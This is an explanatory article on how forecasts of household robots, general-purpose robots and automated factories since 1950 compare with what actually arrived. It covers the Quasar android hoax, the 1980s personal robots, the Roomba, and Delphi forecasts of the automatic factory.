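# Forecasts of general-purpose and household robots, and what happened

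## What is a general-purpose robot, and when has a forecast of one failed?

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical tasks, in places not built for it, without engineers reworking it for each task. A household robot is a robot that does domestic work. Since about 1950, experts, companies and governments have repeatedly predicted dates for robot servants, machines that can handle any object, and factories without workers. Most of those dates passed without the prediction coming true. Industrial robots are common. The world's factories had a record 5 million in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Robots that can switch between different tasks, such as doing the laundry and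 then the dishes, are scarce. Judging the old forecasts requires clear definitions, because a forecaster and a reader may have different machines in mind, and different ideas of when a machine has arrived.

### How a robot clears a table

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, a program selects an action, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. Actuation means producing force and movement with motors, hydraulics or artificial tendons. Manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects, and dexterity is skill at manipulation with fingers or tools.

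Clearing a table takes sensing, deciding and actuation. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, had a robot move two bowls from a table to a draining basket. The robot had two jointed arms, each ending in a two-fingered gripper. For sensing, it had one camera overlooking the scene, one camera on each wrist, and readings of each gripper's position and orientation. Decisions came from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. The model predicted ten small steps at a time, and the arms took ten steps a second. For actuation, the right arm picked up a green bowl and passed it to the left arm, which set it in the basket. The arms then did the same with a blue bowl, stacking it on the green one.

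Other models run the loop faster. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 steps at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so each prediction covers one second of movement. The robot takes only the first 15 or 25 steps before a new prediction, based on more recent images, replaces the rest.

The constant correction matters because grasping often goes wrong. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, consider a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. A camera image shows the cup's shape but leaves its weight and friction uncertain, and a closed gripper may be empty. Jiang and colleagues saw similar failures when the right gripper missed the rim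 of the blue bowl, or when the left one took a shallow hold and the bowl fell as the right one let go. A five-year-old rarely has such trouble. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard proved easier for computers than the perception and movement of a small child.

### Arms, appliances and general-purpose machines

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot broadly as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with "a degree of autonomy". Autonomy means performing intended tasks based on sensing and current state, without human intervention. This excludes some machines that look like robots, such as a manipulator that works only by teleoperation, meaning control by a person at a distance. ISO classes such a machine as a "robotic device". In *What the Home of the Future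 is Missing Today*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the Cornell roboticist Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee argues that a "smart" washing machine or dishwasher might qualify as a robot, since it senses, makes some sort of decision and acts, though few people would call it one. Nobody who promised a robot maid meant a dishwasher, so the word "robot" alone does little to show what a forecast promised.

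The fixed industrial arm is the oldest successful kind. ISO calls it a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The word "multipurpose" can be misleading, because the same arm can switch from welding car bodies to stacking boxes only after engineers give it a new tool and a new program and usually rearrange everything around it. It works in a structured environment, a place such as a welding line where objects are always in the positions its program specifies. If someone always put the bowls on marked spots, the arm could clear the table without a camera by replaying a stored path, but it would miss a bowl that had been moved by the width of a hand. A lights-out factory, which runs without workers on the floor, extends the same arrangement to a whole building.

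Homes are a difficult setting for a general-purpose robot. Siddharth Srivastava, a roboticist at Arizona State University quoted by ASME, says that roads have lanes, lights and rules that limit what others may do, while homes have unpredictable people and all sorts of unique objects. One way around the difficulty is to build a single-task robot, such as a robot vacuum, for a chore that tolerates disorder. Steve Cousins of Relay Robotics, which makes delivery robots for hotels, defends this strategy in the same article, arguing that starting with a general design adds so much complexity that the robot never becomes useful. Sales so far support his view. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put sales of consumer robots at close to 20.1 million in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks. Robots for care at home, which have to cope with less structured surroundings, accounted for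 536 registered sales.

A general-purpose robot would do "not just one task, but many", in the words of an IFR position paper. Generality comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it. Ai and colleagues tested their model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with instructions of three to six steps. They also tested whether the robot would follow an instruction that contradicted its training. In the training data for clearing tables, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the researchers told the robot to do the reverse. A robot that can only repeat the trained routine is more like an industrial arm than its appearance suggests. The new model did significantly better than its predecessors.

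A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body plan, with arms and either legs or a wheeled base. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), is stricter and requires a body, head and limbs that look and move like a person's. Both definitions describe only a robot's shape, so a humanoid could be a single-task machine that only carries boxes from one shelf to another, and a general-purpose robot could be a pair of arms on a cart.

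### Four events behind one date

The forecast "robots will clear the table by the end of 2026" could refer to any of four events, which can be decades apart.

A *laboratory demonstration* is a machine doing the task under conditions that its makers chose. By this standard the forecast has come true, because the robot of Jiang and colleagues succeeded in all 30 trials. When the model had learned only from human demonstrations, it succeeded in 20% of trials after 100 demonstrations and no more than 30% after 300. The rest of the improvement came from further training by trial and error. The conditions were narrow, since the bowls started at random positions but only within a marked area, the basket, two plates and a cup stayed where they were, and the robot did not have to clear the plates or the cup.

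A *product on sale* is a machine that a customer can buy and that the seller offers for the task. The arms and grippers in the experiment are commercial products, but buying them would not give a customer a machine that clears tables. Price also matters. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives separate dates for expensive and affordable products.

*Reliable unattended use* requires the machine to do the job day after day in the customer's own surroundings, with no engineer in the room and no remote operator on call. Thirty successes in a row cannot establish this. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 straight successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰. A robot that fails one time in twenty would still have about a 21% chance of passing this test. A family that used it to clear the table three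 times a day would have a failure about once a week, even if their kitchen were as orderly as the laboratory.

Unattended work also includes noticing that there is work to do. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used simulated household scenes built from a real home and gave robots aims such as tidying the room or hosting guests, without a list of tasks. In one test the robot had only to touch the objects that needed attention. Models that could handle objects on command still struggled to work out what to do. Performance improved substantially when the researchers added a general AI system to plan the work and check the results, but fell again on physical robots.

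*Widespread adoption* means that a large share of the homes or workplaces that could use the machine have one. Among household robots, cleaning robots come nearest to this. *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, counts 32.72 million shipped in 2025. For general-purpose helpers, IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) warned that mass adoption "may not happen in the near or medium term". So the same two-armed machine makes the table-clearing forecast true if the forecaster meant a demonstration, but false if they meant a robot in most kitchens.

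The self-driving car, also a robot by ISO's definition, shows how much time can pass between these events. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 Brooks rode in a forerunner of the Waymo driverless taxi. By 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number Brooks calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. Brooks generalises that new software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Brooks picked the examples, so the 20-year figure is better treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb than as a measured rate.

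Waymo also shows that it can be hard to say whether a robot works unattended. Brooks counts three groups of people who support the driverless cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut a door that someone left open. Brooks has an interest here, because he founded a company whose warehouse robots run without remote operators. Still, the staffing affects the score, because a car with nobody in the front seats fulfils a promise of driverless cars but not a promise of cars that need no human help.

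### Scoring a forecast

A fair score records the forecast's wording, the date it sets, which of the four events it concerns, the outcome, and the slippage. Slippage is the time between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened, or today if it has not happened. Suppose a magazine had promised in 1980 that cars would drive themselves by 1990. If the writer meant a demonstration, the Munich car met the forecast three years early. If the writer meant that most cars would drive themselves, the slippage at the end of 2026 is 36 years and rising. When the wording doesn't specify the event, it is fairest to give both scores, because giving only one lets critics or enthusiasts pick the event that supports their view.

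Most promises take the form "by year X" and fail if the robot arrives late. Brooks mostly writes "no earlier than", which fails only if the robot arrives early, so a pessimist can build a long record of correct forecasts by naming distant years. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, including stairs and clutter, Brooks's dates are no earlier than 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. Brooks takes more risk in predicting that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040. Brooks also scores the predictions personally, and in 2026 declared two "no earlier than 2028" robot forecasts correct about 18 months ahead of time. They will probably prove correct, but a strict scorer would leave them open until 2028.

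A forecaster who promised robot servants by 1985 was wrong about the date, even if the robots eventually arrive, but their absence in 2026 does not show that they will never come. An optimist may wrongly use "not yet" to excuse any number of missed dates, and a sceptic may wrongly treat a missed date as proof that robot servants are impossible. When a predicted robot has still not arrived, the delay so far is only a minimum, so anyone who averages only the delays of the robots that did arrive will make the forecasting record look better than it was.

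Some of the forecasts in that record came from groups. In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts makes forecasts over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds, usually as a median and a spread. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, partly to keep senior or forceful members from swaying the others. Estimates tend to converge from round to round, but that doesn't make them accurate. Panelists can even agree on a year when half of them are thinking of a prototype and the other half of a robot on sale in shops.

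To judge a new promise by the record, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. A company's announcement of a home humanoid for 2028 could belong with earlier promises of robot servants, launches of ordinary household appliances, or recent forecasts about AI software. Each class gives a different estimate, and people who agree on every past date may still disagree about which class fits the new robot.

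## What robots were promised for the home between 1950 and 2020, and what arrived?

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who helped to found cybernetics, expected in 1950 that "humanoid slaves" would be in production in 25 years. *Here come the Robots!* (Lobsenz and Lobsenz, 1950) reported the forecast to American newspaper readers, along with Wiener's opinion that the world was closer to such machines than it had been to radar ten years earlier. No machine could do a servant's work in 1975, and none can do all of it today, so the forecast is 51 years overdue at the end of 2026. If "production" is read more leniently to mean only that factories make human-shaped robots, the forecast came true about half a century late, because several companies now make them.

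Wiener also thought that a real mechanical brain would need to be as large as a skyscraper and might use all the power of Niagara Falls, so he evidently did not expect a robot servant to need one. Lobsenz and Lobsenz had few examples of robot servants. Elektro, a seven-foot metal man from Westinghouse, could smoke, count to ten and give a speech from a vocabulary of 77 words, but it did no housework. Automatic dishwashers, self-defrosting refrigerators and ranges that turned themselves on and off did do housework, and the two writers counted them as robot-like devices already in use.

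### Robot maids on television

In 1959 a newspaper comic strip showed a "mechanical maid" from the design firm Sundberg-Ferar, a serving cart that would float on a cushion of air and carry china and silver to the table, according to Smithsonian's *Recapping 'The Jetsons'*. Meredith Thring, a professor at Queen Mary College in London, built working parts of a robot servant. *1962*, an entry on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, includes photographs of his table-clearing machine from that year. In a laboratory demonstration, the machine performed one step of the chore, removing a mug. A photoelectric cell detected the mug and directed a hand towards it, pressure sensors controlled the grip, and the hand drew back and put the mug on a turntable, which carried it out of the way.

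In 1966 the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* showed Thring's "Able Mabel", which it presented as the robot of 1976. Able Mabel would run a bath at the right temperature, make the bed and lay out clothes. Developing it was supposed to take ten years and £1 million. The machine on screen was a prop. According to *1966*, a Cyberneticzoo entry, a hidden operator apparently moved the arms, and the producers ran the film in reverse so that the robot would seem to plug itself in accurately. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Robot Tricks Were Used on Soviets in the 1950s, Too* describes an earlier robot vacuum, shown at an American fair in Moscow, that someone secretly drove by remote control. No robot like Able Mabel was on sale in 1976, and nobody has one fifty years later.

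In March 1967 Thring showed small-scale models of the "domestic housemaid of the future" to Walter Cronkite, the American news anchor, for a CBS programme about the home of 2001. Smithsonian's *3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids* prints part of the interview. The finished machine would remember its instructions and carry them out on request. It would have to go through doors, climb stairs and avoid running over the baby, and would recharge itself in a cupboard. Thring saw no reason for it to look human and suggested that it might have three or four hands. Cronkite said only that robots "may" help to cook and serve breakfast by 2001. In 2001 no home had a machine that met Thring's clearer specification, and none has one now.

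Isaac Asimov, the best-known writer of robot stories, expected much less. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Asimov (1964) guessed that robots in 2014 would exist but would "neither be common nor very good". One of the fair's prize exhibits might be a large, clumsy, slow robot housemaid that could pick things up, clean and operate appliances. Visitors would throw rubbish on the floor to watch it sort the pieces. General Electric would be showing a film of a neat and brisk "Robot of the Future", which would still not be available in 2014. He also expected gardening robots to have appeared by then.

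Asimov's 1964 forecast about robots was close to right. By 2014 a research robot could fold towels very slowly, robot mowers were on sale, and companies were still showing films of more capable robots. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) credited him with foreseeing single-duty household robots. That is generous, because his essay mentions gardening machines but no robot vacuum. His accuracy did not come from a general doubt about machines, since in the same essay he expected that by 2014 they would do nearly every routine job better than people, leaving most of humanity to tend them and suffer from boredom.

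### The $4,000 butler

Edward Fredkin, an MIT computer scientist, came close to describing the robot vacuum in 1975. In a workshop talk printed in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, he said a useful household robot "could be made almost immediately". It would start with floors. The owner would attach a handle and vacuum a room with it, and the robot would try to repeat the movements when nobody was around. If it missed a dirty spot, the owner would reattach the handle and show it. Later it would learn to take stray socks to the laundry room. Fredkin thought setting the table and washing dishes would be "a little hard".

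He correctly predicted which chore would come first, but nearly all his other measurable predictions were wrong. He imagined a million buyers at $25,000 each and a total market of more than a trillion dollars over 30 years. By May 2005, when the 30 years were up, the most popular robot vacuum had sold 1.2 million units, according to Network World's *A robot in your future?* (2005). Such machines cost $150 to $250, so the sales came to $300 million at most, or 0.03% of a trillion dollars.

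In 1977 Quasar Industries, a small New Jersey company, announced a complete robot servant for the home. Quasar's *The Domestic Android* (1977) advertised "a highly reliable, multiplex, functional domestic servant". It would vacuum, serve dinner, mind the children and answer the door. Kleinfield (1977) reported in the New York Times that the robot would cost $4,000 and go on sale within 20 months, after which Quasar planned to make 45,000 a year. Thousands of people inquired. The company said one man arrived with $20,000 in a suitcase and asked for five.

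Meanwhile, Quasar was touring department stores with a related robot, which was five feet two inches tall, looked like an aerosol can and chatted with shoppers. *The Carnegie-Mellon University Computer Science Department meets 'The Ultimate Home Appliance'* (Fox and Reid, 1977) describes how computer scientists from the university tested it in Pittsburgh. Its hands were glued shut. Covering its faceplate did not change its behaviour, and when one of the scientists put a foot in its way, it kept pushing hard enough to have injured an infant. Yet it crossed the room without hitting anything, so they looked for someone controlling it. About ten feet away, a man in a blue suit muttered into his hand whenever the robot talked. At a second store, a man kept one hand inside a flight bag. When an official whispered to him that the visitors wanted to take the robot for a walk, he stared at it and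 it set off down the corridor.

Quasar's marketing director answered that the touring robots were a magic show, unrelated to the household model, which never arrived. Smithsonian notes that a 1978 children's book described Quasar as real and able to mow lawns and walk the dog. The company's main figures had left by mid-1981. Hoggett's *1977* includes later testimony from a former employee, who said nearly all the company's robots were "totally person operated", and an apology from a journalist who had written up its claims.

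John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, did something more useful than expose the trick. McCarthy (1978), in *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics*, went through the parts that a domestic robot would need and asked how far off each one was:

- *Body.* Nobody had built a robot with two arms that could handle objects and also move about. A single arm cost more than $20,000, five times what Quasar was asking for the complete servant.
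- *Vision.* Helping a guest out of a coat without injury was beyond any existing program.
- *Movement.* Reliable avoidance of children, pets and furniture was somewhat out of reach, and it would probably take several more years to certify a robot as safe for a home.
- *Common sense.* The robot would have to know what to expect if a child began pulling a heavy object off a table, or if it heard thunder while the windows were open. This needed "major breakthroughs".

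Anyone could see from the list that Quasar would have to be ahead of a dozen laboratories in four or five fields at once, but McCarthy could not get a date from it. Blakeslee (1977), in a Stanford press release, recorded his estimate that a real household robot was between five and 500 years away, with 40 years as the central figure. That central date, 2017, has passed, but the range runs to 2477. Such a wide range reflects the uncertainty, but it also makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

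### Personal computers on wheels

Smithsonian's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow* traces the hopes for domestic robots in the 1980s to factories buying more robots, especially in Japan. The other inspiration was the home computer, which had gone from a hobbyist's kit to a major industry in less than ten years. McComb (1983), in *Personal robots*, judged that personal robotics was where personal computers had been in the early to mid 1970s. This time customers could buy the machines. The prices below are mostly from McComb, and the sales figures mostly from Ohno (2018), in *Robotic, But Lovable*.

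| Robot and maker | What it could do | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO 1, Heathkit | Speak, detect intruders, lift 16 ounces with its one arm | $2,500, or $1,500 as a kit | 14,000 |
| RB5X, RB Robot | Wander, learn from collisions, find its charger; vacuum attachment and arm as extras | $1,495 | 800 |
| Topo, Androbot | Roll about under the control of a home computer | $495, or $795 with a voice | 120 to about 1,000 |
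| B.O.B., Androbot | Follow people, tell jokes, carry drinks that someone else put on it | $2,995 announced | None |
| Gemini, Arctec | Map a home, obey spoken commands, recharge itself, sing | $8,995, later $6,995 | About 60 |

The figure for Topo is a range because the sources disagree. Ohno reports that 120 of 650 units of the first model were sold, while Atari Explorer puts the total at about a thousand, plus a few hundred of its successor.

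HERO 1 was the best seller by a wide margin, and Heathkit had designed it to teach people about robots. Owners had to enter its movements step by step on a keypad or guide it with a joystick on a cable. Its "voice recognition" counted syllables, so a HERO 1 programmed to fetch either a Coke or a 7-Up would fetch the 7-Up if someone asked for a Mountain Dew. Bell (1985) concluded in *Robots in the home* that the true home robots then on sale were essentially personal computers on wheels. A manufacturer had conceded much the same in 1983. Popular Science's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated* quotes an inventor admitting that robots could not yet do anything requiring much mechanical or cognitive ability, which left entertaining guests and teaching children as their uses.

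Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari and backer of Androbot, said, "Fun sells." Androbot projected $25 million in sales in 1984, partly because of its planned robot B.O.B., but folded before B.O.B. reached the market. Arctec needed to sell 300 of its Gemini robots in the first year to break even. Michael Fowler, an engineer on the Gemini project, told Ohno that when people asked what the robot could do, the staff would list the singing, the poetry, the alarm clock and the lessons for children, and the visitors would scoff. They wanted a robot that would wash dishes and clothes, clean the house and do the windows.

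Market forecasts of the time were far too high. In April 1984, the board chairman of a technology consultancy predicted that American homes would have 4 to 5 million personal robots by 1990, up from an estimated 4,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house*. That would have been about 5% of households. *Heathkit Hero Robots*, from a collectors' site, reports sales of 4,000 for the cheaper HERO Jr and 3,000 for the HERO 2000, in addition to the 14,000 above. Including the other makers in the table, with the higher count for Topo, brings the total to about 23,000 robots. Other companies also sold some, but even if their sales doubled the total, the forecast would still be more than 80 times too high.

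### Engelberger's servant

Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation made the first industrial robots, repeatedly said over more than 20 years that a robot household servant was within reach. In 1982 the New York Times reported that a prototype named Isaac would probably serve coffee to Unimation's directors in 1985. Engelberger also wanted it to heat snacks in a microwave and wash the dishes, and he expected robot companies to start selling household robots in the 1990s. Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* (2016) reprints the opening of the Times article.

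Fortune's *Invasion of the Service Robots* (1987) describes a $50,000 household robot that Engelberger, who by then had a new company, proposed to develop if he could raise $20 million. It would cook, clean, cut the grass, clear snow and repair the refrigerator. He compared it with the practical nurse who helped his mother for $9 an hour. At that wage, $50,000 would pay for a little under three years of full-time work (about 5,600 hours), so the price would have been reasonable for a robot that could replace the nurse. Engelberger admitted that he had not worked out how the robot would make the beds, a task that Fredkin had thought "isn't that hard".

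David Nitzan, who ran the robotics laboratory at SRI International, told Fortune that it would make more sense to build robots for single jobs, such as cleaning bathrooms. The experience of Engelberger's own company supported Nitzan's view. Its HelpMate, a wheeled robot with a planned price of about $25,000, carried meals through hospital corridors and came to be used in more than 80 American hospitals, but the household helper was never built. Engelberger also predicted that US sales of service robots of all kinds would rise from about $120 million to $2 billion a year by 1995. Most of the $120 million came from undersea work, so that figure is weak evidence about household robots.

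The claims became bolder as the forecast dates passed. Engelberger (2000) argued in *A day in the life of Isaac* that existing technology was enough to build a robot that could do a wide range of chores and care for elderly or disabled people around the clock. In 2003 he told BusinessWeek that, with the right partner, he could prove it in 14 months for about $700,000. At a conference in 2005 he was "surprised and disappointed" that robots were not yet doing people's housework, and blamed a lack of financing.

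It is hard to judge how far a lack of money held Engelberger back, because someone did offer it to him. Frank Tobe, a robotics publisher, recalls in Robohub's *Passion for utility drove Engelberger's vision for robotics* (2015) that he was ready to supply what Engelberger needed. Engelberger refused because he wanted a partner such as Panasonic or Philips, with factories, marketing experience and enough money for a long project. No such company joined him, so nobody ran the 14-month test. Later experience is still evidence against his claims. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he knew of no solid demonstration of even one of them. Those tasks are harder than heating lunch, but they are a large part of a carer's work. Brooks also complains about funding, but he wants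 it for basic research, which Engelberger had thought unnecessary.

### A robot in every home

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts about computing, predicted that household robots would be common and reliable by 2019. By then shops around the world sold robot vacuums, so his forecast was fairly accurate for cleaning floors but wrong for most other chores.

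Kurzweil's general record looks much better, at least by his own scoring. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and only three as wrong. He based his forecasts on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially. He added that the law does not cover other technologies, such as razors. A household robot's computer gets cheaper at the rate Kurzweil describes, but the law gives no reason to expect the same of its motors and gears. His theory therefore supported his robot date less well than his dates for computers.

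In 1987 William Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon told Fortune that service robots were as certain as computing had been 20 years before. In 2005 Network World made a similar comparison, putting robotics about where the PC industry had been in the 1970s, but this time with a warning. Paolo Pirjanian, chief scientist of Evolution Robotics, pointed out that robots had no equivalent of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), no settled standards, little venture capital and no application that people would pay for. In one of the better forecasts of the decade, he expected robot technology to turn up inside other products, and no stand-alone, multi-function robots any time soon.

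Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates popularized the comparison between the robot industry and mid-1970s computing in *A Robot in Every Home*, published in the January 2007 issue of Scientific American. He wrote that robotic devices could become a nearly universal part of daily life. He set no year and expected most of the devices to look nothing like a humanoid, so the article is hard to call simply wrong. In *Robots as domestic servants?*, the technology consultancy TTP revisited it about a decade later and asked what went wrong. When Gates was writing, robots still struggled with repetitive household tasks, let alone finding their way around a home.

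Gates noted that South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. The country missed that target even if robot vacuums count as robots, because most Korean homes did not have one in 2013.

Short-range market forecasts did much better. In 2004 the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the IFR expected the number of domestic robots to grow from about 600,000 at the end of 2003 to 4.1 million at the end of 2007. Gates quoted a later IFR estimate of 2 million personal robots in 2004, toys included, with another 7 million to come by 2008. The magazine IEEE Spectrum, using the IFR's subsequent figures, counted about 7.3 million service robots of every kind at the end of 2008, about a fifth fewer than the 9 million expected. The American forecast of 1984 also looked only a few years ahead and started from machines already on sale, but it was wildly wrong. The later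 forecasts did better because by 2004 buyers had a cheap robot that did a chore, and forecasters only had to guess how many more people would want one.

### Towels, laundry and companions

In 2010 the Californian company Willow Garage introduced the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, for researchers and developers. It cost $400,000. A team at the University of California, Berkeley programmed one to take a towel from a pile, turn it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, and then fold it. Each towel took about 25 minutes. The team reported that the robot eventually folded all 50 towels in its main test, although TTP stresses that it made many mistakes. The demonstration was impressive because the robot had never seen those towels before, and cloth takes a new shape each time someone drops it. It was also about as close as anyone had come to the slow and clumsy robot housemaid that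 Asimov had predicted for 2014. TTP reports that the time per towel had fallen to about one minute a decade later.

Two companies tried to sell laundry-folding machines rather than general-purpose robots. Seven Dreamers Laboratories, in Japan, developed Laundroid, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator that was to sort and fold a load of clothes and cost about $16,000. The company went bankrupt in April 2019. FoldiMate, a start-up, planned to sell a much simpler machine for about $1,000, but users would have had to feed in each garment by hand. It closed without bringing the machine to market.

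Like Bushnell, other companies relied on charm to sell robots. Robots that do no work can find buyers as pets or toys. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which the Computer History Museum lists at $2,000, responded to more than 100 voice commands. The social robots of the 2010s were meant to be something between a toy and a servant. Jibo, an $899 talking robot that sat on a table, reached customers in 2017, and its maker had shut down by the end of 2018. Mayfield Robotics, a start-up within the German company Bosch, stopped work on its $699 rolling companion Kuri in 2018 before general release. Anki, which sold small toy robots in large numbers, closed in 2019. By then a smart speaker that cost far less than Jibo could answer questions and play music. These robots also could not clean dishes or windows, which Fowler's visitors had asked for in 1985.

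### Chores redesigned for machines

The machines that did reach ordinary homes relied on changing the chore to suit the machine. A dishwasher needs no hands or eyes because a person puts the plates in a rack and the machine sprays them all at once. In Cronkite's programme, designers of the imagined home of 2001 took the idea further with a kitchen that moulded plastic plates for each meal and melted them down afterwards, leftovers included, so that there was nothing to wash. Even Engelberger used this approach. The cleaning robot he was developing for shopping malls in 1987 was to drop scraps of fluorescent paper as it went round a room, then follow the trail on its next circuit and sweep it up, so that it did not need to interpret its surroundings.

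The Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002, was a similar compromise. It was a low disc that could get under a couch. The early models had no arm, could not climb steps and did not track which parts of the floor they had already cleaned. More capable machines had failed. Gemini kept a map of its owner's home in 1985, a feature the Roomba line gained only in 2015, according to Ohno. Electrolux's Trilobite steered by ultrasound but cost $1,800, and few people bought it. The Roomba's crude cleaning was acceptable because a missed patch of carpet does little harm and the robot can go over the floor again the next day, but dropping one plate in twenty would not be acceptable in a robot that handles dishes.

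Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, now says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, more than 2,000 times the combined sales of the 1980s machines. But Brooks is not a neutral source, and the figure covers more than two decades, so many of the robots must by now be broken or have been bought to replace earlier ones. Some may never have been used much. Engelberger joked that people bought a Roomba for their mother-in-law, had a few laughs and put it away in the closet. Still, people buy tens of millions of robot vacuums a year, which is hard to explain if most buyers find them useless.

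Some of the old forecasts held up better than others. Fredkin said that a robot would clean floors "almost immediately", and one did, but it took 27 years. Nitzan's advice to build robots for single jobs has proved sound. Thring promised a maid of all work, and a robot vacuum does not partly fulfil that promise.

The forecasters already knew about appliances. This weakens even the better case for partial credit, which counts appliances on the grounds that people wanted less housework and did not care what shape the machine took. Lobsenz and Lobsenz listed the automatic dishwasher among the machines of 1950 and still reported the humanoid servant as something to come. The people who scoffed at Gemini asked for a robot to wash dishes and clothes, although they could already buy a dishwasher and a washing machine. Presumably they wanted it to do the carrying, loading, folding and putting away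 that the appliances left to them. The robot vacuum also leaves work for people, since somebody has to pick the socks up off the floor before it starts, which was the second thing Fredkin's robot was going to learn.

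## What became of the fully automated factory?

Predictions of automatic factories had a firmer basis than predictions of robot maids, because a factory owner, unlike a householder, can rearrange a whole building around its machines. In November 1946 Fortune magazine published "Machines Without Men", in which two Canadians, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, argued that engineers already had the parts for a factory with no production workers. Wartime electronics had supplied devices that could sense, calculate and record. Leaver and Brown wanted to connect these devices to machines that could switch products when given new instructions.

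The A. O. Smith company in Milwaukee had been running a production line with very few workers since the 1920s, without any such electronics. When the line was 30 years old, Time described a machine nearly two blocks long that dragged in flat sheets of steel, shaped and riveted them, and turned out 10,000 car frames a day with 75 men. But the machine made only car frames, and adaptability was the hard part of what Leaver and Brown proposed.

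John Diebold, a consultant whose 1952 book gave the word "automation" its modern meaning, thought that an automatic factory would require owners to redesign their processes, their machines and sometimes the product. According to The American Interest, he doubted that computers would spread quickly through the whole economy. Time reported a less careful forecast by a speaker named Gulick, who said that thinking machines would replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and about 7.5 million workers within ten years. Such a precise figure is hard to take seriously, and employment in American manufacturing kept rising, with interruptions, until 1979. In 1966 a presidential commission surveyed the 36 largest American industries and concluded that 16 would probably see no automation in the next decade.

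The first industrial robot, the Unimate from Engelberger's company Unimation, began operating in 1961 at a General Motors (GM) factory near Trenton, New Jersey. It lifted red-hot door handles from a die-casting line, where machines force molten metal into moulds, and dropped them into cooling liquid, a task workers were glad to give up. The robot ran for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous use, before it went to the Smithsonian, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Few American manufacturers followed GM at first, because labour was plentiful and the robots were expensive and unproven. Japan and Germany, where workers were scarcer and cost more, adopted robots faster.

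### A central computer by 1985

In the 1970s forecasters turned to computers that would run a whole plant. Eugene Merchant, of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, reported the results of a Delphi-type survey in 1975. An international institution for production engineering research, known as CIRP, had asked experts about the future of manufacturing, and they largely agreed on 94 events. Of these, 24 pointed to a fully computer-integrated automatic factory well before the end of the century. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reproduces the three that Merchant considered most important, with the panel's median dates:

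- *1980.* Software to automate and optimise every step in making a part would exist and be in wide use.
- *1985.* Full automation of complete plants, under the control of a central computer, would be "a reality".
- *1990.* More than half of newly made machine tools (lathes, milling machines and other powered machines that shape metal) would belong to linked systems, with automatic handling of parts between stations.

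A median of 1985 means about half the panel expected the event by then, while the rest expected it later or never. The answers may have been several years old when Merchant reported them, since *Nel/mtira Technological Forecast for the Computer Control of Machine Tools* (Davies, Bruce and De Barr, 1975) lists a Delphi-type forecast that he published in 1971.

The forecast for 1980 was wrong about "wide use", regardless of what the best software could do. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* that the technology was good enough for the vast majority of near-term applications, but that manufacturers had only begun to exploit it. Software now plans many cutting paths automatically, but most manufacturers still rely on people to decide how to hold and cut a new part. On a strict reading, the forecast is therefore 46 years late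 at the end of 2026.

The 1985 forecast is harder to score, because a single plant could be enough to make something "a reality". In the early 1980s the Japanese company Fanuc opened a factory near Mount Fuji where machine tools cut metal through the night with almost nobody present. People still assembled the products by day. A sympathetic scorer could say the factory demonstrated part of the forecast, but the plant as a whole did not run itself, and few factories of the time came close to doing so. The 1990 forecast was wrong, because most new machine tools sold that year were still stand-alone machines.

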